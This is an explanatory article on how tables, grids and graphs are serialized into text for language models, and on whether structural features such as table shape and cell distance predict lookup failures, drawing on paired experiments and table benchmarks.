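# Can the structure of task data predict where language models will fail?

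## How tables, grids and graphs are turned into text

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. People also give these models material that isn't prose, such as spreadsheets, database extracts, maps, board positions, and networks of roads or friends. Some models accept pictures, but this material usually reaches them as a single sequence of characters, so a person or a piece of software first has to write out the table or map in that form. This step is called serialization.

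In *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, Lo, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that a matrix written as text can keep every entry, but relations that depend on layout, such as "in the same column" or "next to", are conveyed only by the order of the entries and the separators between them. They call this mismatch serialization friction. It raises the question of whether someone who knows only the shape of the data can predict where a model will go wrong before running it. The first step is to work out, mostly by counting, which entries end up next to each other in the text.

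### Tokens, attention and position

Before a language model reads text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens rather than letters. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, describe tokens as the units a model reads and writes. A token may be a common word, part of a rare one, a digit or a comma. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts its usual size at 50,000 to 200,000.

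Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the two symbols that appear side by side most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. If one zero often follows another, "00" becomes a symbol, and later perhaps "000". The merges depend only on frequency, not on where one table cell ends and the next begins.

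The model then converts each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. The model scores how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in their contents in proportion to the scores. This is how the "40" in a stock table can pick up the fact that it belongs to "bolts". Attention can reach back over thousands of tokens in one step, so distance is no barrier in principle. But it only reaches backwards, so if the question comes after the table, the model processes the table's tokens without using the question.

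If attention scores depended only on content, they would not distinguish one comma from another. Models therefore also use position information, which marks where a token is in the sequence or how far apart two tokens are. In a standard text model, this information is a single count, such as "token 212", with no row or column number. The model has to compute that token 212 is directly below token 148.

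### One table, three notations

Here is a small stockroom table.

| Item | Shelf | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| bolts | A | 40 |
| hinges | C | 15 |
| screws | B | 90 |

Row-major order writes it one row after another:

```
Item, Shelf, Stock
bolts, A, 40
hinges, C, 15
screws, B, 90
```

The line breaks help a person see the columns, but in the model's input a line break is one more symbol in the sequence, such as the one between "Stock" and "bolts".

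Column-major order writes one column after another:

```
Item: bolts, hinges, screws
Shelf: A, C, B
Stock: 40, 15, 90
```

JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, usually holds a table as a list of records:

```
[{"Item": "bolts", "Shelf": "A", "Stock": 40},
 {"Item": "hinges", "Shelf": "C", "Stock": 15},
 {"Item": "screws", "Shelf": "B", "Stock": 90}]
```

Suppose somebody asks how many hinges there are. The row-major text puts "hinges" and "15" on the same short line, but a reader has to match the third value to the third header to know that 15 is the stock figure. The column-major text makes it clear that "15" belongs to "Stock", but the reader has to count to match the second item with the second stock figure. JSON requires neither count, but it is longer because it repeats a column name for every value. It uses nine names for nine values, where the other two notations need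 three, and would use 256 for a table of 256 cells.

Column-major text comes in two kinds, and the difference matters when interpreting experiments on tables. The version above puts each header beside its own values. The other lists all the headers first, followed by columns of bare values, so the reader has to count both columns and rows to place a value. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two and use the first kind for their main comparison with row-major text. Their hypothesis of relational locality is that a model recovers a relation more reliably when the text keeps its parts close together, which row-major text does for rows and column-major text does for columns.

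### How far apart neighbours end up

Number the places in the line from 1 and leave headers aside for the moment. In a table with C columns in row-major order, the cell in row r and column c stands at place

(r − 1)C + c

because r − 1 full rows of C cells come first, followed by c cells of its own row. Its right-hand neighbour stands at (r − 1)C + c + 1, which is 1 place further on. The cell below it stands at rC + c, which is C places further on. There is an oddity at the edges: the last cell of row r has place rC and the first cell of the next row has place rC + 1, so the two touch in the line although they sit at opposite sides of the table. Column-major order swaps the roles. With R rows the place is (c − 1)R + r, vertical neighbours are 1 apart and horizontal neighbours R apart.

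The experiments of Ma and colleagues use tables of 256 cells in several shapes, from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. For those two extremes the distances between neighbouring cells come out like this:

| Order | Neighbours | 64 by 4 | 4 by 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-major | side by side | 1 | 1 |
| Row-major | one above the other | 4 | 64 |
| Column-major | side by side | 64 | 4 |
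| Column-major | one above the other | 1 | 1 |

Both tables have 444 pairs of neighbouring cells. In row-major order, the cells in a pair are on average 2.7 places apart in the tall table and 28.2 in the wide one.

The distance from a cell to its header follows a different pattern. If a table with C columns has a single header line at the top, the cell in row r comes rC places after its column's header. For the bottom row, that distance is 256 places in both tables, and the averages are similar, at 130 for the tall table and 160 for the wide one. However, the tall table has only 4 column names to count through, while the wide one has 64. The number of columns and the distance to the header are therefore different properties, though they are easy to confuse.

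Whether vertical neighbours matter depends on the data. On a map or a chessboard, the position of one square above another is part of the meaning. In the stockroom table, the rows could come in any order, so it doesn't matter that hinges are above screws, only which cells share a row or a column. In row-major order, two cells in the same row are at most C − 1 places apart, while two cells in the same column can be up to (R − 1)C places apart. These maximums are 3 and 252 for the tall table, and 63 and 192 for the wide one.

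### Why no order keeps every neighbour close

Changing the order of the cells cannot remove the problem. In particular, no order puts every pair of neighbours the same distance apart in the text. *Sum index and difference index of graphs* (2020) uses the same row-by-row numbering, counted from zero, to show that two different distances are enough for any rectangular grid and that one is never enough. In any grid bigger than 2 by 2, one distance is not enough because some cell has three neighbours, and at most two positions in a line are at any given distance from it.

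The longest distance between neighbouring cells also has a lower limit. The bandwidth of an ordering is the largest distance it puts between two neighbours, and the bandwidth of a grid is the smallest bandwidth that any ordering can reach. Jarmila Chvátalová proved in 1975 that the bandwidth of a rectangular grid with more than one cell equals its shorter side, according to Andreescu, Stromquist and Šunik in *Bandwidth reduction in rectangular grids*. So any ordering of an n by n grid leaves some pair of neighbours at least n places apart.

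Both 256-cell tables therefore have bandwidth 4, which row-major order reaches for the tall table and column-major order for the wide one. The 64 in the table of distances above comes from the choice of order. In a 16 by 16 table, however, every order leaves some neighbours 16 or more apart.

Three orderings of a 3 by 3 grid show the floor at work:

```
row by row     back and forth     diagonal
1 2 3          1 2 3              1 2 4
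4 5 6          6 5 4              3 5 7
7 8 9          7 8 9              6 8 9
```

The back-and-forth ordering puts 3 next to 4 in the grid, but it also puts 1 next to 6, and those are five places apart in the sequence. In the other two orderings, neighbouring cells are at most 3 places apart. No ordering can lower that maximum, which we can show by writing the numbers in one at a time and stopping as soon as every row or every column has at least one. In the diagonal ordering we stop at 4, when the top row is full and each column has a number. No column is full yet, because a full column would have put a number in every row, and we would have stopped earlier. So each of the three columns has a filled cell touching an empty one. The pairs are 3 and 6, 2 and 5, and 4 and 7.

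The general step depends only on the stopping number, k. The three filled cells hold three different numbers no larger than k, so the smallest is at most k − 2. Its empty partner will get at least k + 1, so the two numbers are at least 3 apart. The same argument works for any n × n grid, with n in place of 3.

The theorem limits only the largest distance between neighbours, and typical neighbours can be closer together. Written row by row, the 3 by 3 grid has six pairs of neighbours at distance 3, while the diagonal ordering has four. Peter Fishburn and Paul Wright proved that four is the minimum for any ordering that keeps all distances to 3 or less. Andreescu and colleagues showed that in an n by n grid with n at least 3, if two well-chosen pairs of neighbours are allowed to be any distance apart, all the other pairs can be within n − 1 places of each other. The theorem also assumes that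 each cell appears once. Writing the grid out twice, by rows and then by columns, puts every pair of neighbours side by side in one of the copies but doubles the length of the text.

### Graphs, which have no natural order

A graph in the mathematical sense is a set of points, the nodes, with links between some of them, the edges. A metro network is one. Take four nodes, with edges between 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. An edge list names the linked pairs:

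```
(1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 4)
```

An adjacency list gives each node followed by its neighbours:

```
1: 2, 3
2: 1, 3
3: 1, 2, 4
4: 3
```

An adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 wherever an edge joins the two:

```
0 1 1 0
1 0 1 0
1 1 0 1
0 0 1 0
```

These formats keep different information together. The edge list puts the two ends of each edge side by side but scatters the neighbours of node 3 over three entries. If the list were long and in random order, a reader would have to search all of it to find them. The adjacency list puts them in one block. In the matrix, no entry names its nodes, and because the matrix is a grid, the distance formula applies to it too.

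The formats also differ in length. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2026) includes an example graph with 19 nodes and 33 edges. Its edge list has 33 pairs, and its adjacency list has 66 neighbour entries. A matrix for the same graph needs 19 × 19 = 361 entries, 295 of them zeros.

Unlike maps and boards, graphs can also be renumbered freely, because the numbers on the nodes have no meaning. A graph with n nodes can be numbered in n! ways (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 24 for the small graph. Swapping nodes 1 and 2 in that graph gives the same set of edges, so only 12 of the sets are distinct. The number of distinct edge sets can therefore be smaller than n!, which is an upper limit. For 19 nodes the limit is about 120 million billion. Even with the numbering fixed, the four edges can be listed in 24 orders, and each edge can start from either end, which makes 384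 correct edge lists. Herbst and colleagues separate these choices into node labelling, the data structure with its ordering, and syntax, meaning whether the edges appear as plain text, JSON or program code. A model is invariant if it gives the same answer under all such choices, and researchers can test for this by rewriting one graph many times.

### When tokens and cells do not match

All the distances so far are in cells, but the model's position information is in tokens, and token boundaries may not match cell boundaries. This commonly happens with numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models and the early Llama models from Meta give every digit its own token, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for each number of one, two or three digits. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama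 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left. A cell with 40217 becomes "402" and "17", and one with 4021 becomes "402" and "1", so the token "402" stands for 402 hundreds in the first cell and 402 tens in the second.

The number of tokens between two cells depends on how a model's tokenizer splits numbers. In a 4 by 64 table written in row-major order and filled with five-digit numbers, vertical neighbours are 192 tokens apart for Llama 3.1 and 384 for Qwen, assuming that every separator is its own token.

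Tokenizers often don't give separators their own tokens. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) point out in *SubTokenTest* that tokenizers merge runs of spaces, which plain-text tables use to align columns, and join delimiters to the contents of the next cell. In text maps for puzzle games such as Sokoban, each character represents one square, such as a wall, a box or the player, but one token may contain several squares.

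Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Stuck in the Matrix*, examined how OpenAI's tokenizer splits a grid of dots. When spaces separate the dots, each dot takes one token. Without spaces, up to about 32 dots can merge into one token, but the merging is irregular, and shorter runs often split into two. A row of 300 dots, the widest they tested, could therefore take 300 tokens or as few as ten. They could not check Anthropic's tokenizer because it is private.

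*ARC-AGI* is a set of puzzles on small coloured grids, which programs usually write with one digit per colour. An ordinary tokenizer would merge the digits of neighbouring squares into two- and three-digit tokens, but developers can prevent this if they control the model. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) cut its puzzle solver's vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64, which made such merges impossible.

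## What the claim says and what would test it

A structural feature is a property of task data that anyone can count without running a model, such as the number of columns in a table or the number of places between two of its cells. A structural predictor is a rule that forecasts failure from structural features alone, for example "if a row-major table has more than 30 columns, expect values from the wrong column". Someone may have chosen the threshold of 30 by studying a model's past mistakes, but applying the rule to a new table only requires counting its columns.

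Some features of a task can be measured only by solving it. For example, finding the length of the shortest way out of a maze requires solving the maze, while counting its squares does not. A researcher who generates test mazes by program can use both features, but a company that screens questions before sending them to a model can use only the kind that doesn't require a solution, because it wouldn't need the model if it already had the solution.

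### Other things that predict failure

Input length is as easy to measure in advance as the number of columns. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and put irrelevant text between the facts and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama 3.1 8B still recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the facts came right before the question, so the distance between facts and question can't be the whole cause. The effect was uneven even in these older models. GPT-4o, for example, still added up variables without a mistake across 30,000 blanks. Length doesn't capture how the parts of an input are arranged, so a structural predictor is only interesting if it forecasts failures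 better than length.

The number of reasoning steps a question requires does not depend on how the data is written down. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) used questions that chain several facts from a database of linked facts. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro stayed flat or fell as the chains grew longer, while a much smaller model with special training did best on chains of five links.

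A notation can also cause errors just because it is unfamiliar. In *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026), a system trained on tables in one notation lost accuracy when tested on tables in another, and recovered most of it after training on the new one. The notations were Markdown and CSV, which both normally list a table row by row, so mainly the punctuation changed.

Researchers also forecast failure from the model's own behaviour. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) computed 17 uncertainty scores for each program a model wrote. Given a random pair of one failing and one working program, even the best score ranked the failing one as riskier only 60% to 70% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing would give 50%. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked models to rate themselves, and for most of them confidence was not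 the most informative rating. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) comes closer to a structural predictor because it forecasts errors before the model writes anything. But it uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the prompt, so the model still has to process the input first.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead predict a model's performance from the question. They had a language model grade each test question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning it demands. These grades don't depend on the system being tested, but they are judgements rather than counts. One scale, volume, covers a rival explanation for failures on large grids, which is that longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake that spoils the whole answer. Suppose a model fills in each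 cell correctly 99.5% of the time, whatever the grid's size, and its errors are independent. It will get a whole 12 by 12 grid right 49% of the time, but a 20 by 20 grid only 13% of the time.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is an association between structure and failure, such as models failing more often on wide tables. A stronger, causal version is that changing only the notation of a table changes a model's accuracy on it. The most useful version would be a forecast, in which a rule derived from some items and models identifies the failures on new items and new models.

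A forecast can succeed without the causal version of the claim being true. If a company's widest tables all come from its finance department, which also asks the hardest questions, the number of columns will forecast failure quite well. But rewriting the tables won't reduce failures, and the rule probably won't hold at another company. Conversely, notation may affect accuracy but hardly improve a forecast, because it affects too few questions or its effect varies too much from model to model.

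Forecasting single items is also a stricter test than forecasting an average. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that averages 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The average can't be used to predict which problems the model will solve and which it will miss, even when some are plainly easier than others.

### The argument in four premises

The case for structural prediction rests on four premises, and each could fail separately.

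| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some tasks depend on relations that the text leaves implicit. | The answer depends on where entries stand, and only order and separators show where that is. | Such tasks are rare, or the usual notations spell the relation out. |
| 2. Models recover implicit relations less reliably than explicit ones. | Accuracy drops when the same content moves to a notation that hides the needed relation, and the errors involve that relation. | Accuracy stays level, or the drop disappears once length and familiarity are equal. |
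| 3. The loss is large beside other sources of difficulty. | Changing the notation moves accuracy about as much as changing the model or the question. | Changing the notation moves it by a point or two. |
| 4. The loss persists in newer models and in systems with tools. | Current models still show it on tasks where they make mistakes, even with tools. | It shrinks towards zero as models improve, or tools remove it. |

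The first premise is the easiest to establish. One task Lo and colleagues use is transposing a matrix, which means turning its rows into columns. Only the positions of the numbers matter for this task, whereas adding up all the numbers doesn't depend on position. The notation also matters, because JSON labels every value with its column and row-major text does not.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that the type of model belongs in this description too. When two binary numbers are written one after the other, a digit of their product can depend on digits far away. Wei instead put the product of every pair of digits on a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, which updates each cell from its neighbours, learned the rule from numbers of up to 6 bits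 and then made no errors in tests with 4,096 bits. Transformers, the attention-based networks behind today's language models, failed on the same grid once the numbers were longer than in training. A layout that makes a task easy for one kind of network may therefore not help another, so experiments on the second premise have to use language models themselves.

### The objection from attention

The idea that models recover implicit relations less reliably faces an objection in principle. In some older networks, the number of steps needed to connect two words grew with the distance between them. With attention, that number doesn't grow, so it shouldn't matter whether two cells are 1 place or 64 places apart. A model can also learn to count separators to work out which column a value belongs to.

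Models do learn to count in this way. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Inside the model they found a running count of the characters since the last line break. Altering the count changed where the model broke the line. They also found internal signals for row and column numbers in Markdown tables, so at least one language model reconstructs part of a table's layout from the sequence.

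But the count is approximate. Early in the network, a probe (a small classifier trained to read the count from the model's internal activations) was typically off by about five characters, and the signals grew less precise as the count rose. The estimate became more accurate in later layers. On larger tables, the row and column signals resembled the character count. If they also grow less precise as the numbers rise, a model could easily distinguish column 2 from column 3 but still confuse column 41 with column 42. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

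The general reply to the objection is that an architecture can be capable of a computation that training doesn't make reliable. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained the same small transformer in two ways to multiply four-digit numbers. Ordinary training on questions and answers gave less than 1% accuracy, and a larger network did no better. In the other method, the training examples at first included the intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed. The final model reached 100% accuracy without writing any steps. The architecture was capable of the task, but ordinary training got stuck before the model learned to combine the distant digits.

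Even the random numbers that start training can affect how a network does a task. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) trained two-layer networks to sort lists, a task for which one layer is enough. Whether a network used its second layer depended on those numbers.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories about what transformers can do with how transformers performed. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. One reason is that "easy" predictions often rest on a hand-designed network, which training may not find. One task was to return the entry at a given position in a list, which is similar to finding a value in a table. Small transformers learned it at every size tested, up to 256. When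 large language models answered without writing out any reasoning, they succeeded on short lists but failed as the lists grew towards 128 entries.

All this shows that the objection doesn't prove layout is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that layout matters in the models people use. The multiplication and sorting networks were tiny, and when Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason in writing before it answered, it solved most of their tasks at the largest size. Only experiments on language models can settle the second premise.

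### Why the comparison has to be paired

A benchmark score alone is poor evidence for this claim. Suppose a model scores 80% on narrow tables and 60% on wide ones. The wide tables may be longer, cover harder subjects or come with harder questions. Ma and colleagues point out that, even if everything else is equal, adding columns to a row-major table lengthens every row and moves the values further from their headers, so the lower score could come from the table's shape or from the way it was written out.

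A paired comparison gives the model the same table and the same question in two notations. Imagine 300 tables, each in row-major and column-major text. The model answers 120 correctly in both notations and 80 in neither. It gets 85 right only in row-major text and 15 right only in column-major text. Its accuracy is 205/300, or 68%, in row-major text and 135/300, or 45%, in column-major text. The difference is

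(85 − 15) / 300 = 23 percentage points.

The 200 tables with the same result in both notations don't affect the comparison. An obscure subject or a difficult question can't explain the difference, because it is present in both versions of a table. If notation had no effect, the other 100 tables would split roughly evenly, like coin tosses, and a split of 85 to 15 would happen by chance far less than once in a billion tries. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Ma and colleagues use on their own pairs.

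Pairing removes differences between tables, but changing the notation can change several things at once. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) wrote the same facts in four formats and found that the table format used the most tokens, so the formats also differed in length. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compared seven notations for linked facts, but the naming scheme changed along with the syntax, and the design did not separate their effects. Lo and colleagues compared text with images, which differ in much more than layout.

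The cleanest solution is to keep exactly the same tokens and change only their order. Ma and colleagues did this with lists of records such as "Red=apple" and "Blue=river", asking a model which value occurs in both of two named groups. With 16 values per group, accuracy was 33% when each group's records were together and 11% when the groups were fully interleaved. With 8 values, it fell from 36% to 24%. Length and unfamiliar punctuation can't explain these drops, so they are good evidence for the second premise. However, the results come from one small model that got most questions wrong even in the better order.

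When a test has to change the notation, it helps if the claim predicts a reversal that unfamiliar notation would not explain. If models did worse on column-major text only because less of it appeared in their training data, they should do worse on it for tables of every shape. Relational locality predicts that they will do worse on it for tall tables and better for wide ones.

### How large the loss is, and whether it lasts

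Paired tests also show how much notation matters compared with other factors. *PetriBench* (2026) asks questions about Petri nets, diagrams in which counters move from place to place according to rules. It gave four models the same questions in three notations: a compact edge list, JSON and an XML format. Notation made a comparatively small difference for most types of question and a much larger one for a single type. JSON and XML generally gave better accuracy than the edge list despite much longer prompts, the opposite of what one would expect from length alone.

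A larger study found an even smaller effect of format. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) had 11 models write database queries from a description of the database in one of four formats. When the models searched the description with file tools, average accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 75.4% across the formats, a difference that was not statistically significant. By comparison, the strongest models scored 21 points higher than the openly available ones. The small difference between formats is evidence against a large effect of syntax, but weaker evidence about implicit relations, because all four formats make it fairly plain which column belongs to which table.

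Individual models varied more. The gap between a model's best and worst format was 1.8 to 5.4 points for the three strongest models and 9.8 to 20.1 for the five open ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from a leading laboratory, had a gap of 12.2. Each combination of model, format and set-up had about 100 runs, so five more or fewer correct answers would change a score by about five points, and the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

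It is harder to judge whether the loss persists in newer models, because notation can't make much difference when a model gets nearly every problem wrong or nearly every problem right. In *GTA* (2026), a benchmark of graph problems, the gap between the best and worst format was 2.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which did badly in every format. The gap was 9.2 points for QwQ-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, but only 2.8 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 1.9 for DeepSeek-R1. The smaller gaps in the stronger models count against the fourth premise, but a fair test needs problems hard enough that current models still get many of them wrong.

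Search tools add a complication, because a model still has to know what to search for. In the worst case McMillan observed, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches for a query when a large database description was in a compact new format, and 3 for the same query when the description was in YAML, a common format. McMillan attributes the extra searches to unfamiliar keywords rather than layout.

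## Looking up values in tables

To look up a value in a table, a model has to find the right row and the right column. If relational locality is correct, the model should fail to find the right column more often in row-major text, and the right row more often in column-major text. Ma and colleagues tested this with a lookup task.

### The same table in two orders

Each question gives a value from one column and asks for the value from another column in the same row, for example, "What is the Stock in the row where Item is hinges?" The real tables had random strings for names and six-digit values, and no value appeared twice, so a model could not guess an answer from general knowledge.

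Ma and colleagues generated 300 tables in each of five shapes, from 64 by 4 to 4 by 64, all with 256 cells. They wrote each table once in row-major order and once in column-major order with each header beside its values. They tested three small models on questions about the tables, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini. The numbers below are column-major accuracy minus row-major accuracy, in percentage points.

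| Model | 64 by 4 | 16 by 16 | 4 by 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen 3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

Row-major text was far better than column-major text for the tallest tables and far worse for the widest. Unfamiliar notation would not explain this reversal. On square tables, the two Qwen models did about equally well with both orders, but Phi did clearly better with column-major text. The table shape at which the better order changes therefore depends on the model.

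### Right row, wrong column

The wrong answers were nearly always real values from the table, so Ma and colleagues could check which cell each one came from. On the 4 by 64 tables in row-major text, Qwen Coder's answer came from the right row 69.0% of the time but from the right column only 4.0% of the time, and it was correct 2.7% of the time. A cell picked at random would be in the right row 25% of the time and in the right column 1.6% of the time.

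So the model usually found the right record, then picked almost at random among its 64 fields. About 1 in 26 of the answers from the right row was correct, compared with 1 in 64 for random guessing. On the 64 by 4 tables in column-major text, the pattern was reversed, with 77.0% of answers from the right column, 7.0% from the right row and 6.7% fully correct. If the question asked for the stock of hinges in the stockroom table, a wrong answer from the right row could be the hinges' shelf, and a wrong answer from the right column could be the stock of screws.

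This could be because the parts of the lost relation are far apart in the text, or because the model has to count to connect them, for example by matching the 40th value in a row to the 40th header. The table experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The experiment with lists of records such as "Red=apple" removes the need to count, because every record names its own group. As described earlier, accuracy still fell when the groups were interleaved. Ma and colleagues also tested intermediate arrangements, with each group split into 2, 4 or 8 blocks. Each doubling of the number of blocks lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 7.6. Keeping related items together therefore seems to help even without counting, at least for Qwen Coder, the only model in that experiment.

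### Changing rows and columns separately

When every table has 256 cells, more columns always mean fewer rows. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 16 table shapes, in which the numbers of rows and columns varied independently, using 150 new tables per shape. They used the results to estimate how doubling the number of rows or columns changes the odds of a correct answer. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 20% means odds of 0.25.

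| Order | Odds after doubling the rows | Odds after doubling the columns |
|---|---|---|
| Row-major | × 0.80 | × 0.41 |
| Column-major, each header beside its values | × 0.41 | × 0.71 |
| Column-major, all headers first | × 0.65 | × 0.48 |

These ratios let us work out an expected accuracy for one shape from the accuracy for another. With row-major text, accuracy was 52.0% on 32 by 4 tables, which is odds of 0.52/0.48 = 1.083. Getting from there to 4 by 32 takes three doublings of the columns and three halvings of the rows:

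1.083 × 0.41³ × (1/0.80)³ = 0.146

Odds of 0.146 correspond to an accuracy of 0.146/1.146, or about 13%. The observed accuracy was 8.0%, or 12 correct answers out of 150, while the formula predicts 19. Chance could account for a gap of that size.

With column-major text and headers beside their values, accuracy on 32 by 4 tables was 21.3%, or odds of 0.271:

0.271 × 0.71³ × (1/0.41)³ = 1.41

That gives an accuracy of about 58%, and the observed accuracy was 58.0%.

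This is a check of fit, not a forecast, because the ratios come from the same data, including these two shapes. Testing a forecast would require estimating the ratios from some shapes or models and then predicting the results for others.

All the ratios are below 1, so extra columns lower accuracy on column-major text too. This may be partly because doubling either dimension doubles the number of cells. Doubling the columns while halving the rows keeps the number of cells the same, and multiplies the odds by 0.41/0.80 = 0.51 in row-major text and 0.71/0.41 = 1.73 in column-major text.

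Averaged over all 16 shapes, the two main formats scored almost the same, 34.0% for row-major text and 36.4% for column-major text, so a benchmark that reported only those averages would miss the effect. Column-major text with all the headers at the start scored 6.0%, so writing a table by columns helps with wide tables only if the headers move too.

### Limits of the experiment

The three models have about 3 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The prompt also told them to return only the value, so they couldn't count the columns in a written reasoning trace before answering.

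The tables were artificial, and the value that identified the row had a different type from the other values, which may have made it easier to spot than in an ordinary table. Ma and colleagues planned to use the larger Mistral-7B as their third model but ran Phi instead.

They also excluded the part of the study meant to test the effect of adding coordinate labels to the cells, because the prompts had repeated the identifying value from the question beside every cell, which effectively labelled the rows. Unfortunately, explicit labels would have directly tested whether the hidden relation causes the errors. The remaining results show that order has a very large effect on these models, but they don't identify the internal mechanism.

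### Finding a cell by name or by position

Researchers had tested table lookup before, though mostly by changing the markup and not the order. Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Table Meets LLM*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seven simple tasks on Wikipedia tables. These are four of their results with tables in HTML, the markup language of web pages:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Say where the table begins and ends | 96.7% | 98.3% |
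| Give the position of a value | 44.0% | 73.3% |
| Give the value at a position | 47.3% | 59.5% |
| List the values in a numbered row | 42.0% | 50.2% |

GPT-3.5 scored 6.76 points higher on average when tables were in HTML than when they were in plain text with separators. More than half of that advantage came from one task, counting the table's rows and columns. For GPT-4, the average advantage was 3.4 points.

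Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Leaving out the single worked example lowered GPT-3.5's average score by 30.38 points, and its accuracy at giving the position of a value fell from 44.0% to 9.3%. Some of its errors may therefore have come from ambiguity about how to answer, such as whether to number the rows from 0 or 1. Putting the question after the table instead of before it lowered the score by 6.81 points, which makes sense because each token can attend only to earlier text.

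Sui and colleagues also removed questions that GPT-3.5 consistently got right, so the reported scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary questions. Microsoft's *Improving LLM understanding of structured data and exploring advanced prompting methods*, a summary of the study, gives 65.43% as the highest overall accuracy, but that figure is for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's scores with HTML average 73.6%.

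The study tested old models, but its results still influence how people design tests. *SleuthBench* (2026) cites it as a reason to give models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a Python tool instead of putting the table in the prompt.

*NeedleInATable* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of asking for a table cell. One uses names from the table, such as "What is the result on 20 August 1960?" The other gives only a position, such as the 3rd row and 4th column. The tables came mostly from Wikipedia and statistical reports.

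| Model | By name | By position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.0% | 65.9% |

All four models did better when the question contained words they could match to the table. This fits the second premise of the case for structural prediction, that models recover implicit relations less reliably than explicit ones. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers, had by far the smallest gap between questions with and without matching words. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its reasoning, though it also differs from the other models in size and training.

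When models were asked for cells by position in tables cropped to sizes from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32, accuracy fell as the tables grew, and it was higher in the first and last rows than in the middle. The row number in these questions is known in advance, so it could serve as a structural feature alongside table size.

Another part of the study comes close to testing relational locality on real tables. Wang and colleagues transposed Wikipedia tables and wrote them out row by row, which lists the original table column by column, with each header beside its values. Wikipedia tables usually have more rows than columns, so relational locality predicts lower accuracy for the transposed tables.

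In Markdown, all nine general-purpose open models without built-in reasoning scored 4 to 15 points lower at finding values by name. GPT-4o lost only 1.2 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.8. In HTML, the pattern was less regular, and two of the nine open models improved.

This is weaker evidence than a paired comparison because Wang and colleagues chose the cells at random for each table, so the questions probably differed between the two versions. Tables with headers down the side may also be less familiar to the models. Still, the results are mostly in the predicted direction, and the smaller losses of the two stronger models suggest that the order of a table affects them less.

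### Longer tables and more formats

*LongTableBench* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested 52 models on 850 questions, with each table in seven formats: Markdown, HTML, JSON, LaTeX, SQL, XML and CSV. Inputs ran up to 128,000 tokens. The paper reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for partly correct answers.

Exact matching, one of the six question types, is close to simple lookup. GPT-4o scored 79.0 on it, DeepSeek-R1 71.2 and Qwen2.5-3B 17.1. Qwen2.5-3B is one of the three models Ma and colleagues used, so their results come from models that are generally poor at table lookup.

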